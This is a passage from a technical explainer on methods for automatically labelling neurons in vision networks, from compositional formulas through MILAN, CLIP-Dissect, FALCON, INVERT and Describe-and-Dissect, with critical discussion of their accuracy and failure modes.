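These tests used formulas of up to three concepts and a beam of five, while Mu and Andreas used up to ten concepts and a beam of ten, so the percentages may differ for their formulas. A wider beam is less likely to miss the best formula, but a longer formula gives the search more chances to discard the correct beginning.

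A small difference in IoU can change what a reader concludes about a unit. For one ResNet-18 unit, beam search found "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", with an IoU of 0.0435, which looks like a unit for bedding. The optimal formula, "(pillow OR pool table) OR swimming pool", scores 0.0466 and looks polysemantic. For another unit, beam search found a combination of butcher's shops, rubble and meat, with an IoU of 0.0687, while the optimal formula was "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop", with 0.0691. In both cases the optimal formula fits the mask slightly better but is not obviously a better description. If such near-ties are common, the share of units that count as polysemantic could depend on which formula the search returns.

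In the remaining cases, the two formulas had the same IoU but joined the concepts differently. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms to support this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which excludes only flowers in dining rooms, and these do appear in the dataset.

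On Broden, the optimal search took about 96 minutes per unit on one graphics card, roughly as long as the original beam search with a beam of five. A layer of 512 units would take about 34 days. La Rosa and Gilpin also used their pixel counts to speed up beam search, which reduced the time to about two minutes per unit but no longer guaranteed an optimal result.

### Formulas without hand-labelled images

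Even an optimal formula can contain only the concepts that someone has labelled in the probe images. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that don't require outlining objects. One builds logical formulas from the class labels that an image dataset already has. The other, Linear Explanations, uses a weighted sum instead of logic, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which can show that a unit responds more strongly to dogs than to cats. It can take its concept labels from a model that matches images with text. In the paper's comparison of methods on two vision networks, Linear Explanations gave the best descriptions overall.

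*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) keeps the logical formulas and the IoU but uses an open-vocabulary segmentation model to outline the concepts. Such a model labels each pixel of an image with a word from a list the user writes, whereas the segmentation model in the 2020 version of Network Dissection had a fixed vocabulary.

For the units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the formulas for the strongest activations had a mean IoU of 0.079 with the segmentation model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones. Each method measures IoU against its own outlines, so the higher score does not show that the new labels are better. The two methods shared only 56% of their labels for these activations. Some differences were minor, such as "CD player" and "video player" for the same unit. Others were mistakes by the segmentation model, which often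 identified vertical tanks as arcade machines.

La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate the formulas on a scale from 1 to 5. Both methods averaged 3.53 for how many of the concepts appeared in the regions where the unit was active. The new method scored 3.19 for whether the concepts had the right level of detail, compared with 2.98 for the human annotations.

The open-vocabulary method had a clearer advantage on a network that classifies bird species. No suitable bird images with outlines drawn by people were available, so the formulas relied on annotated scene photographs. This produced labels such as "pool table" and "car", which have nothing to do with identifying birds. Participants rated these formulas 1.51 for relevance to the task, compared with 4.30 for the open-vocabulary ones. The open-vocabulary word list was written with birds in mind, which probably helped.

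Users can also add words after seeing the results. One unit in the scene network got a formula about brand names, but its images suggested that it responded to shops and shop windows, which ADE20K does not label. When La Rosa and Gilpin added these words, the new formula included them and had a higher IoU. Adding a word that does not fit does little harm because the search leaves it out.

However, someone has to look at the images to know which word is missing, as the readers of Mu and Andreas's formulas did. Even then, adding some words does not help, because segmentation models are built mainly to find objects, and La Rosa and Gilpin report that they still handle visual patterns poorly. A unit that responds to vertical rails may therefore still be described by a list of objects that have them.

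## Training a captioner to describe neurons with MILAN

Network Dissection and its successors choose a unit's label from a list of words, so a unit that responds to something outside the list gets a wrong or roundabout label. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), which needs no such list because it treats labelling as image captioning. A model trained on human descriptions receives the images that activate a unit most strongly and generates a phrase describing what they have in common.

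One unit in a scene-classifying network responds to grass when animals are nearby, but not to grass alone. A person can describe it as "grass near animals", but Mu and Andreas's formulas can't, because they combine the labels of single pixels, and a grass pixel has no label for the animal next to it.

### What the captioner receives

MILAN represents unit i by its exemplar set, which contains every input x whose activation f_i(x) exceeds a threshold η_i:

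E_i = { x : f_i(x) > η_i }

For a convolutional unit, an input is an image patch the size of the receptive field. There are too many possible patches to list, so Hernandez and colleagues take the 15 probe images that activate the unit most. In each image they mark the region where the activation is above the 99th percentile of the unit's values. Mechanical Turk workers saw much the same kind of display in the 2014 hand-reading study, but with 60 images instead of 15. The captioner does not receive the activation values or any image that leaves the unit inactive.

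### The annotations

Training MILAN requires captions for sets of image regions, but the captions in existing datasets describe the whole scene in a single photograph. Hernandez and colleagues therefore collected a new dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, from the exemplar sets of units in seven networks.

| Network | Task | Training images | Units annotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | classification | ImageNet | 1,152 |
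| AlexNet | classification | Places | 1,376 |
| ResNet-152 | classification | ImageNet | 3,904 |
| ResNet-152 | classification | Places | 3,904 |
| BigGAN | generating images | ImageNet | 3,744 |
| BigGAN | generating images | Places | 4,992 |
| DINO | learning without labels | ImageNet | 1,200 |

DINO is a vision transformer and the only one of the seven networks that is not convolutional. It splits an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with the others. Its 1,200 units are the first 100 in each of 12 layers.

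Three Mechanical Turk workers described each unit, producing about 60,000 captions for about 20,000 units. (The project page of Hernandez and colleagues gives 17,000 units and nearly 60,000 captions, but three captions per unit would make only 51,000.) Workers had to summarize everything inside the marked regions in one sentence and were warned that the regions might show several different things. Before starting, they had to pick the best caption for each of two units from another network.

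Annotators took about 30 seconds to write each caption and were paid eight cents for it. The 60,000 captions took about 500 hours and cost a little under $5,000 in wages. Describing more networks requires no more annotation, provided that the captioner also works on networks nobody has annotated.

The captions average four to five words. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, adjectives make up 24% of the words in captions for the first layer and 10% for the fifth, which fits the previous finding that early units respond to colours and later ones to objects. The three workers often disagreed. For one ResNet-152 unit they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The first caption lists some of the things in the regions, the second describes what the regions have in common, and the third covers only one kind of thing.

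### The two models

Hernandez and colleagues used these captions to train models of two probabilities. The first, p(d | E), is the probability that a person would describe the exemplar set E with the phrase d. The second, p(d), is the probability that a person would use d to describe an arbitrary unit.

For p(d | E) they adapted Show, Attend and Tell, an image-captioning network from 2015. It works in three steps:

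1. Run each of the 15 images through a ResNet-101, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, whose weights stay fixed.
2. At five depths of this classifier, multiply the activation maps by the mask of the marked region and add up the values over all positions. Joined together, these sums form one list of numbers per image.
3. Generate the phrase one word at a time. Before each word, an attention mechanism decides how much weight each of the 15 images gets. The phrase ends after 15 words at the latest.

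The five depths give the captioner information about colours and edges as well as objects. The mask makes the marked region count most, but the surroundings still have an effect because a value deep in the classifier depends on a large part of the image.

The model for p(d) is a small language model that Hernandez and colleagues trained on the text of the captions, without any images.

### Why the most probable caption is not the best description

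An ordinary captioner returns the phrase with the highest p(d | E), which tends to be generic because a common phrase gets a fairly high probability for almost any image. In *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) measured this tendency in a captioner trained on everyday photographs. They took the five most frequent captions in its training data, such as "a man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", and for each test image kept only those that named an object missing from the image. In 73% of the images, the captioner gave one of these wrong captions a higher probability than one of the captions people had written for that image.

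MILAN corrects for this with pointwise mutual information, or PMI. The PMI of a phrase and an exemplar set compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they had nothing to do with each other:

pmi(d; E) = log [ p(d, E) / ( p(d) · p(E) ) ]

Since p(d, E) = p(d | E) · p(E), the term p(E) cancels, and the two trained models are enough to calculate the rest:

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

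A phrase scores well if it is much more probable for this unit than for units in general. For example, "objects" scores poorly because it is a probable caption for every unit.

PMI alone goes too far in the other direction. Subtracting log p(d) rewards a phrase for being rare, and the rarest phrases are those that nobody would write. Common function words such as "the" count against a phrase, so the winning text is often broken English. Wang and colleagues reduced the effect with a weight λ on the second term, and Hernandez and colleagues adopted this weighted PMI:

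wpmi(d) = log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d)

With λ = 0 this is ordinary captioning, and with λ = 1 it is PMI. The formula equals (1 − λ) · log p(d | E) + λ · pmi(d; E), so MILAN's λ = 0.2 gives the caption's log probability a weight of 0.8 and PMI a weight of 0.2.

Suppose a unit responds to dog faces, and the two models assign the following invented log-probabilities to three candidate phrases.

| Phrase | log p(d \| E) | log p(d) | PMI | Weighted PMI (λ = 0.2) |
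|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | −2 | −3 | 1.0 | −1.4 |
| dog faces | −2.5 | −7 | 4.5 | −1.1 |
| faces dog snouts | −9 | −15 | 6.0 | −6.0 |

Ordinary captioning would return "animals", the most probable phrase for these images. PMI would return "faces dog snouts", which is very improbable for this unit but even less probable for others. Weighted PMI returns "dog faces". It scores 0.5 lower than "animals" in the first column, but it is rarer by 4, which adds 0.8 at a weight of one fifth.

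"Dog faces" beats "animals" only if the weight λ is above 0.125, so with a weight of 0.1 the method would have returned the vaguer phrase. Theory doesn't determine the best weight. Wang and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 1 on a validation set, and the best one ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the captioner and the language model.

The number of possible phrases is unlimited, so MILAN first generates candidates and then ranks them. Beam search, which Mu and Andreas used for formulas, builds phrases word by word under p(d | E) and keeps the 50 most probable at each step. MILAN then calculates the weighted PMI of the final 50 phrases and returns the one with the highest score. Limiting the choice to these 50 is a second safeguard against broken English, since a phrase like "faces dog snouts" would rarely be among them. However, it also excludes a specific phrase if the captioner assigns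 it a much lower probability than 50 vaguer ones.

### Agreement with human descriptions

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues compared its phrases with the human captions of units that it had not seen in training. They used BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, developed to compare a generated sentence with a human one by meaning and not by exact wording. BERT, a language model, turns every word of both sentences into a list of numbers that depends on the word's context. The measure then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other sentence. Averaging these similarities over the words of the generated sentence gives a precision, averaging over the words of the human sentence gives a recall, and the score combines the two. (Both terms here refer to words, not to the images that activate a unit.)

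Zhang and colleagues found that raw scores fall in a narrow range, so they offer a rescaled version in which 0 is the average for two random sentences and 1 is a perfect match. Hernandez and colleagues do not state which version they used, but some of their scores are close to zero, which suggests the rescaled one.

For the comparison with earlier methods, MILAN was trained on the annotations of all networks but one and tested on the remaining one. "Plain captioning" is the same captioner without the pointwise mutual information (PMI) term.

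| Network left out | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Plain captioning | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN scores highest on all four networks, but the comparison favours it. Its captioner was trained on phrases by the same kind of worker who wrote the reference captions, so it also learned their style. Compositional Explanations produces logical formulas, which do not read like a worker's phrase even when they are accurate. It scores near zero, far below Network Dissection, which is surprising because its formulas overlap better with the units' active regions. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the formulas' complexity and partly to the method's smaller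 vocabulary, since they ran Network Dissection with segmentation models that cover more concepts.

Plain captioning is a fairer comparison, because it differs from MILAN only in the scoring. The PMI term adds between 0.01 and 0.08.

All of these figures are low. On the rescaled version, MILAN gets about a third of the way from a random sentence to a perfect match. The three workers' captions also agree poorly with each other, scoring between 0.17 (ResNet-152 on Places) and 0.27 (AlexNet on Places). MILAN agrees with people more than people agree with one another, but its descriptions are not necessarily better than theirs. A short, typical phrase can be moderately similar to three very different captions, and MILAN's phrases are short and typical. They average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the workers. Across more than 51,000 descriptions, they use about 1,000 different words, while the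 workers used 4,600. Although MILAN has no fixed vocabulary, it uses no more words than Broden has concepts.

Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues (2024), in *MAMI*, later used the same annotations to retrain MILAN's captioner on the Places networks. The original split into training and test units was not public, so they made their own. They got 0.40 for AlexNet where Hernandez and colleagues had reported 0.47, 0.31 for ResNet-152 instead of 0.28, and 0.53 for BigGAN instead of 0.52. Given differences of that size, the gain of 0.01 from PMI on one network means little, though a gain on all four is harder to dismiss. Newer captioners scored only slightly higher than MILAN. *DeViL* (2023) reports an average of 0.362 for MILAN, and 0.381 and 0.382 for two newer captioners trained on MILANNOTATIONS. Disagreement among the workers is probably a large part of why the scores are not higher.

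BERTScore may also understate real differences between methods. The Lily Weng Lab compared MILAN with its own later method, Describe-and-Dissect, on the output units of a classifier, where the correct label is the class name. Describe-and-Dissect led by only 0.008 in BERTScore but by 0.18 in a measure of whole-sentence similarity.

### Networks unlike those in the training data

MILAN saves labour only if the captioner works on networks for which nobody has written captions. Hernandez and colleagues checked this by training it on some of the seven networks and testing it on others that differed in one respect. For comparison, they also trained it on 90% of a single network's units and tested it on the other 10%.

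| Trained on | Tested on | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of one network's units | the other 10% | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| convolutional networks | vision transformer | 0.34 |
| networks trained on ImageNet | networks trained on Places | 0.30 |
| networks trained on Places | networks trained on ImageNet | 0.33 |
| classifiers | BigGAN | 0.34 |
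| BigGAN | classifiers | 0.27 |

The scores fall for unfamiliar networks, but not drastically. The vision transformer result is the most encouraging, because the captioner had seen only convolutional units and still did about as well as on AlexNet. BigGAN shows the largest drop, from within-network scores of 0.49 and 0.52 to 0.34 for a captioner trained only on classifiers.

These tests stay fairly close to the training data. All seven networks were trained on ImageNet or Places, two collections of ordinary photographs, and the captioner's own image classifier was trained on ImageNet too. A network for X-rays or satellite images would be much further from the captioner's training data than any of them. Hernandez and colleagues call the tests a sanity check and warn that the captioner may behave unexpectedly far outside its training domain.

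### What the captioner gets wrong

Hernandez and colleagues published several failures, and three of them stand for three kinds of error.

| Unit | Human caption | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fifth layer | yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects | noodle dishes |
| BigGAN | sea life | similar color patterns |
| DINO | the crowd | athletes |

In the first case, the images included brass instruments, and the captioner mislabeled them as something more familiar. In the second, its training data had no sea life, and it produced a phrase that fits many units. In the third, it described the athletes in the picture, although the marked regions showed the crowd around them. The captioner's design allows this last error because the masked values still carry information about the rest of the image.

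Examples that Hernandez and colleagues picked at random show other errors. For one AlexNet unit, the worker wrote "horizontal lines" and MILAN wrote "diagonal lines". For a DINO unit, MILAN returned "Sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on", which was cut off at the captioner's limit of 15 words, counting commas. When a unit responds to several things, the captioner also tends to leave some out. It missed the cupcakes for a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. In an example from Fauzulhaq and colleagues, the retrained captioner wrote "roofs and roofs" for a unit whose images showed rooftops, windows, part of a pizza and the arm of a shirt.

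A wrong concept is the most troublesome of these errors because it looks like a correct label. Network Dissection gives a unit no label if its best IoU is below the cut-off. MILAN always returns a phrase, because it uses weighted PMI to rank phrases for the same unit and Hernandez and colleagues set no minimum score. A reader who sees "noodle dishes" has to look at the unit's images to find out that the description is wrong.

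Vague phrases are easier to spot, and they seem to be common. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) used a text-to-image model to generate pictures of what a label describes, then checked whether the unit responds more strongly to them than to ordinary photographs. On their scale, 1 means the unit always responds more strongly to the generated pictures, and 0.5 is chance. In six networks, MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, while two other automatic methods averaged between 0.73 and 0.96. MILAN's labels included "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". Kopf and colleagues point out that such phrases are hard to draw, so the generated pictures probably account for part of the low score. "White areas" could be an accurate label for a unit in an early layer, but "similar patterns" would not help a person predict the unit's response any better than it helps an image generator.

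### Looking for face units in networks trained on blurred faces

Hernandez and colleagues argue that people should judge an interpretability tool by whether it gives them information they can use, and they tried MILAN on several practical problems. In two, they used the labels to decide which units to switch off. In a third, they searched the labels to audit networks.

To keep networks from learning information about particular people, another research group had blurred every face in ImageNet and released classifiers trained on the blurred images. Hernandez and colleagues audited these classifiers to see whether they still developed units for faces. They ran MILAN on a subset of the convolutional units in 12 of the networks and on the same units in networks trained on the ordinary images. They then selected every unit whose description contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth" and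 inspected each one by hand, using exemplar sets made up only of unblurred images.

Hernandez and colleagues counted 213 face units in the ordinary networks and 142 in the networks trained on blurred images. Blurring reduced the number by a third, but many units still responded to unblurred faces. Several of the 142 seemed to prefer particular groups, such as women's faces or Asian faces, though not exclusively. Fifteen images per unit is limited evidence for such a preference, and the researchers word the finding cautiously.

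Hand inspection removed units whose descriptions mentioned a face by mistake, but it could not recover face units that MILAN had described in other words, such as "people" or "athletes", because nobody looked at those. Both counts are therefore probably too low. Comparing them is valid only if MILAN misses about the same share of face units in both groups of networks, which the audit did not check. The captioner had learned only from networks trained on unblurred images, so it may well miss a larger share in the blurred group. If so, blurring removed fewer face units than the counts suggest.

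## Labeling neurons with CLIP and no annotated data

MILAN required about 500 hours of human captioning, and Network Dissection required images in which people had outlined the objects. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) instead takes unlabeled images and a list of words. It uses CLIP, a model OpenAI had already trained to match images with text, to measure how well each word fits each image.

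### How CLIP compares images and words

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) has an image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called its embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a word or sentence into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on a very large collection of images with accompanying text. Each training step uses a batch of image-text pairs and adjusts the encoders so that each image's embedding moves closer to the embedding of its own text and farther from those of the other texts in the batch.

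The similarity of an image and a text is the inner product of their embeddings, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. If both embeddings have length 1, this equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

CLIP can therefore classify images without further training, and a user can add a class by typing its name. To sort photographs into dogs, cats and cars, a user types in the three names and assigns each photograph to the name with the highest similarity.

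### From similarities to a label

CLIP-Dissect needs a network to study, a probe set of N images and a concept vocabulary of M words. It works in three steps.

1. **Compare every image with every word.** Run the images and the words through CLIP's encoders and store the similarities in a table P with N rows and M columns. The entry P(i, m) is the similarity of image i and word m.
2. **Record the unit's activations.** Run the same images through the network under study. For each image, average the unit's activation map over all positions, which leaves one number per image. Together these numbers form the unit's activation vector q, with N entries.
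3. **Choose the word.** Compare q with every column of P, and return the word whose column matches best.

A column of P replaces the human annotations of Network Dissection. Broden has outlines of every dog, whereas CLIP-Dissect has one number per image for how well the word "dog" fits. Since nobody has to mark the concepts in the images, the images and the words can come from different sources, and changing the vocabulary only requires editing a text file. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words and the ImageNet validation images, sometimes adding Broden's images without their labels.

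### Four ways to match a unit with a word

The result depends heavily on what "matches best" means in the third step. Oikarinen and Weng tried four functions.

**Cosine similarity** is the cosine of the angle between q and the word's column, treated as vectors. All N images count, including the thousands that barely activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that these images get too much weight.

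**Rank reorder** measures how closely the order of images by fit to the word matches their order by the unit's activation. Suppose a unit has activations of 9, 5 and 1 on three images, but the word fits the second image best, then the first, then the third. The function reassigns the activations to follow the word's order, so the images get 5, 9 and 1. The score is the negative distance between the two lists, so identical orders get the highest possible score, 0. The function compares only the 5% of images that activate the unit most.

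**WPMI** is the weighted pointwise mutual information that MILAN uses to prefer specific phrases over generic ones. MILAN had to train two models to estimate the probabilities, whereas CLIP-Dissect calculates them from P. The probability of word t for image x is

p(t | x) = exp(a · P(x, t)) / Σ exp(a · P(x, s)),

where the sum runs over all words s in the vocabulary, and the constant a controls how strongly the best-fitting words dominate. Let B be the set of images that activate the unit most, 28 in Oikarinen and Weng's experiments. The probability that the word fits all of them, p(t | B), is the product of the single probabilities, and it takes the place of p(d | E) in MILAN's formula. For the second term, which lowers the score of words that fit many units, the method averages p(t | B) over all the units in the layer, so a unit's label depends partly on its neighbours.

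**SoftWPMI** changes how the images enter the product. WPMI includes exactly 28 images for every unit, although one unit may have 10 images that show its concept and another 100. SoftWPMI instead gives each image a probability m of belonging to B. This probability falls in even steps from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the 100th, and it is 0 for all the others. The factor p(t | x) in the product becomes

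1 + m · (p(t | x) − 1).

An image with m = 0 contributes a factor of 1, so it has no effect. An image with m = 1 contributes p(t | x), as in WPMI. For values in between, the factor cannot fall below 1 − m, which limits how much one image that doesn't fit t can lower the score.

In the following invented example, a unit has ten top images, nine of dogs and one of a fence, all with m = 0.97. The last two columns give the logarithm of the product, before the second term.

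| Word | Probability for each dog image | Probability for the fence | WPMI | SoftWPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.5 | 0.00001 | −17.8 | −9.5 |
| thing | 0.2 | 0.2 | −16.1 | −15.0 |

Under WPMI, the single fence image lowers the score for "dog" so much that "thing" gets the highest score. Under SoftWPMI, the same image lowers the score for "dog" by only 3.5, and "dog" clearly gets the highest score. A complete mismatch with the most activating image lowers the score by more, 6.2, so the order of the images still matters.

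### Tests on units with a known label

Unlike hidden units, the output units of a classifier have official labels. ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 1,000 output units, one for each class, and the correct label for each is its class name. Oikarinen and Weng gave CLIP-Dissect the 1,000 class names as its vocabulary and counted how often it chose the right one.

| Matching function | Correct, average over four probe sets | Correct, ImageNet validation images |
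|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 10.4% | 15.9% |
| Rank reorder | 68.4% | 89.8% |
| WPMI | 61.2% | 87.0% |
| SoftWPMI | 76.8% | 95.0% |

The same CLIP similarities produce 10% or 77% correct labels depending on the matching function. The averages are lower than the results on ImageNet images because two of the probe sets contain other kinds of images.

SoftWPMI's lead over WPMI is less certain than its lead over cosine similarity. When the vocabulary is the 20,000 common words, many class names, such as "sea lion", are missing, so Oikarinen and Weng measured how close in meaning the chosen word was to the class name. On ImageNet images, WPMI scored 0.530 and SoftWPMI 0.526, against 0.279 for MILAN. Network Dissection, which has to use Broden's images and concepts, scored 0.295. Oikarinen and Weng also chose WPMI's settings because they worked best on this layer, and they chose SoftWPMI's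 membership rule by comparing results. The 95% figure is probably a little optimistic, although a few settings can't account for a gap of more than 60 points.

A second test compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into the 365 scene classes of Places365. For 267 of the network's output units, the class name is also a Broden concept. Both methods used Broden's images and vocabulary, but only Network Dissection used the human annotations. CLIP-Dissect labeled 155 of the 267 units correctly (58.05%), and Network Dissection labeled 117 correctly (43.82%).

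CLIP-Dissect is also much faster. These are the times for five layers of ResNet-50 on the same graphics card:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 3 min 50 s |
| MILAN | 55 min 30 s |
| Network Dissection | more than 4 hours |
| Compositional Explanations | well over 14 hours |

The five layers have 3,904 units, so CLIP-Dissect needs about 0.06 seconds per unit. It is fast partly because the table P does not depend on the unit, so the method computes it once and reuses it. It also compares one number per image, while the two older methods compare masks pixel by pixel.

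Hidden units are harder to label. Crowd workers rated the labels for hidden units 3.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.61 for randomly chosen words. CLIP-Dissect always returns a word, but its SoftWPMI score helps separate good labels from bad ones. Two evaluators rated the labels of 500 randomly chosen units from 0 (the label doesn't fit most of the unit's top ten images) to 1 (it fits most of them). Labels with a SoftWPMI score above 0.16 averaged 0.75, and the rest averaged 0.53. By this cut-off, 70% of the units in the scene-trained ResNet-18 and 78% of those in ResNet-50 have a usable label.

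### "Underwater" for blue and "zebra" for stripes

Oikarinen and Weng also examined units in the early layers of ResNet-152, which mostly respond to simple patterns. CLIP-Dissect labeled several colour units correctly, as well as a unit that responds to text in images, which MILAN missed. Three units in the first layer show where it goes wrong:

- One got the label "underwater" but probably responds to blue.
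- Another got "zebra" but probably responds to stripes.
- A third responds to white backgrounds, which CLIP-Dissect missed entirely.

In an early layer of ResNet-50, the method labeled four units "snorkeling". MILAN described three of them as responding to green objects or to blue and green objects.

The three first-layer units, like the AlexNet unit that Network Dissection labelled "sky", respond to patches too small to contain an animal or a scene (7 by 7 pixels in a ResNet). CLIP-Dissect cannot take this into account, because it averages the activation map into one number, which discards the positions where the unit was active, and CLIP's similarity refers to the whole image. If a unit is active on a zebra's stripes, the method uses only the fact that the unit was active on a picture that CLIP matches with "zebra". The white-background unit is the extreme case, because CLIP's similarities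 mostly reflect the object in the picture and the unit responds to everything else. Oikarinen and Weng name this loss of spatial information as the method's main limitation.

The other cause is CLIP itself. It learned from text that accompanies pictures, and people who caption a photograph of a zebra usually write "zebra", not "stripes". A word can therefore match an image well because it names something that usually appears with the feature. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) shows a similar error. Given a picture of a lemon next to an eggplant, CLIP chooses "purple" with high confidence when asked for the colour of the lemon, and "yellow" for the eggplant. "Purple lemon" fits the picture better than "yellow lemon" because CLIP associates purple with eggplants, so the phrase covers both objects. When the lemon is red and the eggplant green, colours CLIP associates with neither object, its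 choice between the two colours is almost random.

The second term of the WPMI formula may add to the problem in early layers, where many units respond to colours. If "blue" fits several other units in the layer better than the one being labelled, the term lowers its score for that unit, and a rarer word such as "snorkeling" can score higher.

People made the same mistake when they described the "underwater" unit for MILAN's training data, so the error is not specific to CLIP. If nearly all the images that strongly activate a unit are underwater photographs, nobody can tell from those images whether the unit responds to the colour or the scene. The last-layer test does not expose such errors, because "zebra" is the correct label for an output unit for zebras.

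CLIP-Dissect works only where CLIP does, so it may fail on a network trained on astronomical images. A single word is also often too little to describe a unit. Oikarinen and Weng tried two-word labels, choosing from the 100 best single words for each unit, but found the results inconsistent and the search slow.

### Cropping images and discarding misleading words

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduces FALCON, which keeps CLIP but addresses both causes of error. The group applied it mainly to the last layer before the output, in networks trained without labels.

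1. **Crop the images.** Take the images that activate the unit above a threshold. Use Grad-CAM, a technique that estimates from the network's gradients which parts of an image raise the activation, and cut out those parts.
2. **Find captions.** With CLIP, match each crop to the five most similar captions in LAION-400M, a collection of captions for about 400 million images.
3. **Score the words.** Extract the nouns, verbs and adjectives. A word's score is the average, over all crops, of the highest similarity among the crop's captions that contain the word. A crop without such a caption counts as 0.
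4. **Discard misleading words.** Find images that resemble the top images in all the network's other features but activate this unit only weakly. Repeat the captioning for these images, and remove any word that also turns up there.

One unit responds to komondors, large white dogs with a corded coat. Its highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). Since the weakly activating images also showed white dogs, FALCON removed "white" and "dog" and kept the other four.

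The last step works only if the probe set contains the misleading feature without the real one. Photographs of white dogs that aren't komondors are easy to find, but photographs of zebras without stripes are not, so this step could not remove "zebra" from the description of a stripe unit. Cropping would help more there. Removing words can also discard useful information. "Dog" was true of the unit's images, and without it, a reader who doesn't know what a komondor is has to guess that the unit responds to an animal.

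FALCON also leaves most units without a description. It describes a unit only if more than ten images activate it above the threshold, which was true of about 20% of the units Kalibhat and colleagues studied. For some of these units, the images had nothing recognizable in common. Images that strongly activated two units at once were often easier to describe. When Kopf and colleagues tested FALCON on a ResNet-18, they could apply it only to layers 2 to 4.

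### Matching without a describing model

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, object to using CLIP or similar models at all, because MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and FALCON all explain one network with another that nobody fully understands either. Their method, INVERT, goes back to human labels, but it only needs labels for whole images, not outlines.

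INVERT treats the unit as a detector and measures how well its activation separates images with a concept from images without it. Its score, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen image without it. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit unrelated to the concept scores about 0.5. Unlike Network Dissection, INVERT needs no activation threshold and takes weak activations into account.

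INVERT's concepts are the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 473 broader categories, such as "truck", which Bykov and colleagues derived from WordNet, a dictionary that organizes words by meaning. INVERT joins these concepts with AND, OR and NOT, using the beam search of Mu and Andreas. The search is much faster than theirs because it combines one yes-or-no label per image instead of a mask.

The highest AUC usually belongs to a narrow concept with few images, so Bykov and colleagues let the user set the minimum share of the probe images that a formula must cover. For a unit that responds to large vehicles, a low minimum gave "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" as the best formula, which covers 0.3% of the images and has an AUC of 0.96. Raising the minimum to 1% gave a broader formula about public transport and motor vehicles, with an AUC of 0.82.

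INVERT also tests whether the match could be due to chance. The AUC corresponds to the Mann-Whitney U test, which gives the probability of so large a difference between the two groups of images if the concept were irrelevant. For one unit, a deliberately poor label had a probability of 0.35, while the labels that INVERT chose were all below 0.005. But the test assumes that someone picked the label before looking at the data, and INVERT uses the data to pick the best of 1,473 concepts and many more formulas. Even if a unit were unrelated to every concept, about seven concepts would fall below 0.005 by chance, so the reported probabilities make the labels look more certain than they are.

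INVERT found the correct class for 73% to 87% of the output units in three ImageNet classifiers, and Network Dissection for 19% to 20%. The comparison disadvantages Network Dissection, which had to use masks made from rectangular boxes around the objects. An output unit also produces only one value per image, so it has no activation map to compare with the masks.

INVERT avoids the associations of a describing model, but its labels can also be misleading. It labeled one unit in a ResNet-18 "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues could correct this label because they knew from earlier work that networks trained on ImageNet tend to respond to Chinese watermarks, which have no label in the dataset. When they added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the unit's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

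### Language models enter the pipeline

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, a method that needs no predefined vocabulary. It combines three pretrained models without further training.

1. **Add crops.** Cut out the regions where the unit is most active and add them to the probe set, alongside the whole images.
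2. **Write captions and summarize them.** Take the images and crops with the highest average activation. BLIP, a captioning model, describes each one in a sentence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then shortens the captions and writes a phrase of one to five words for what most of them have in common. It produces five candidate phrases.
3. **Test the candidates.** Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws ten pictures for each phrase. The network under study processes all 50, and the method ranks them by how strongly they activate the unit. The winning phrase is the one with the best combination of high ranks and similarity, measured with CLIP, between its pictures and the unit's original images.

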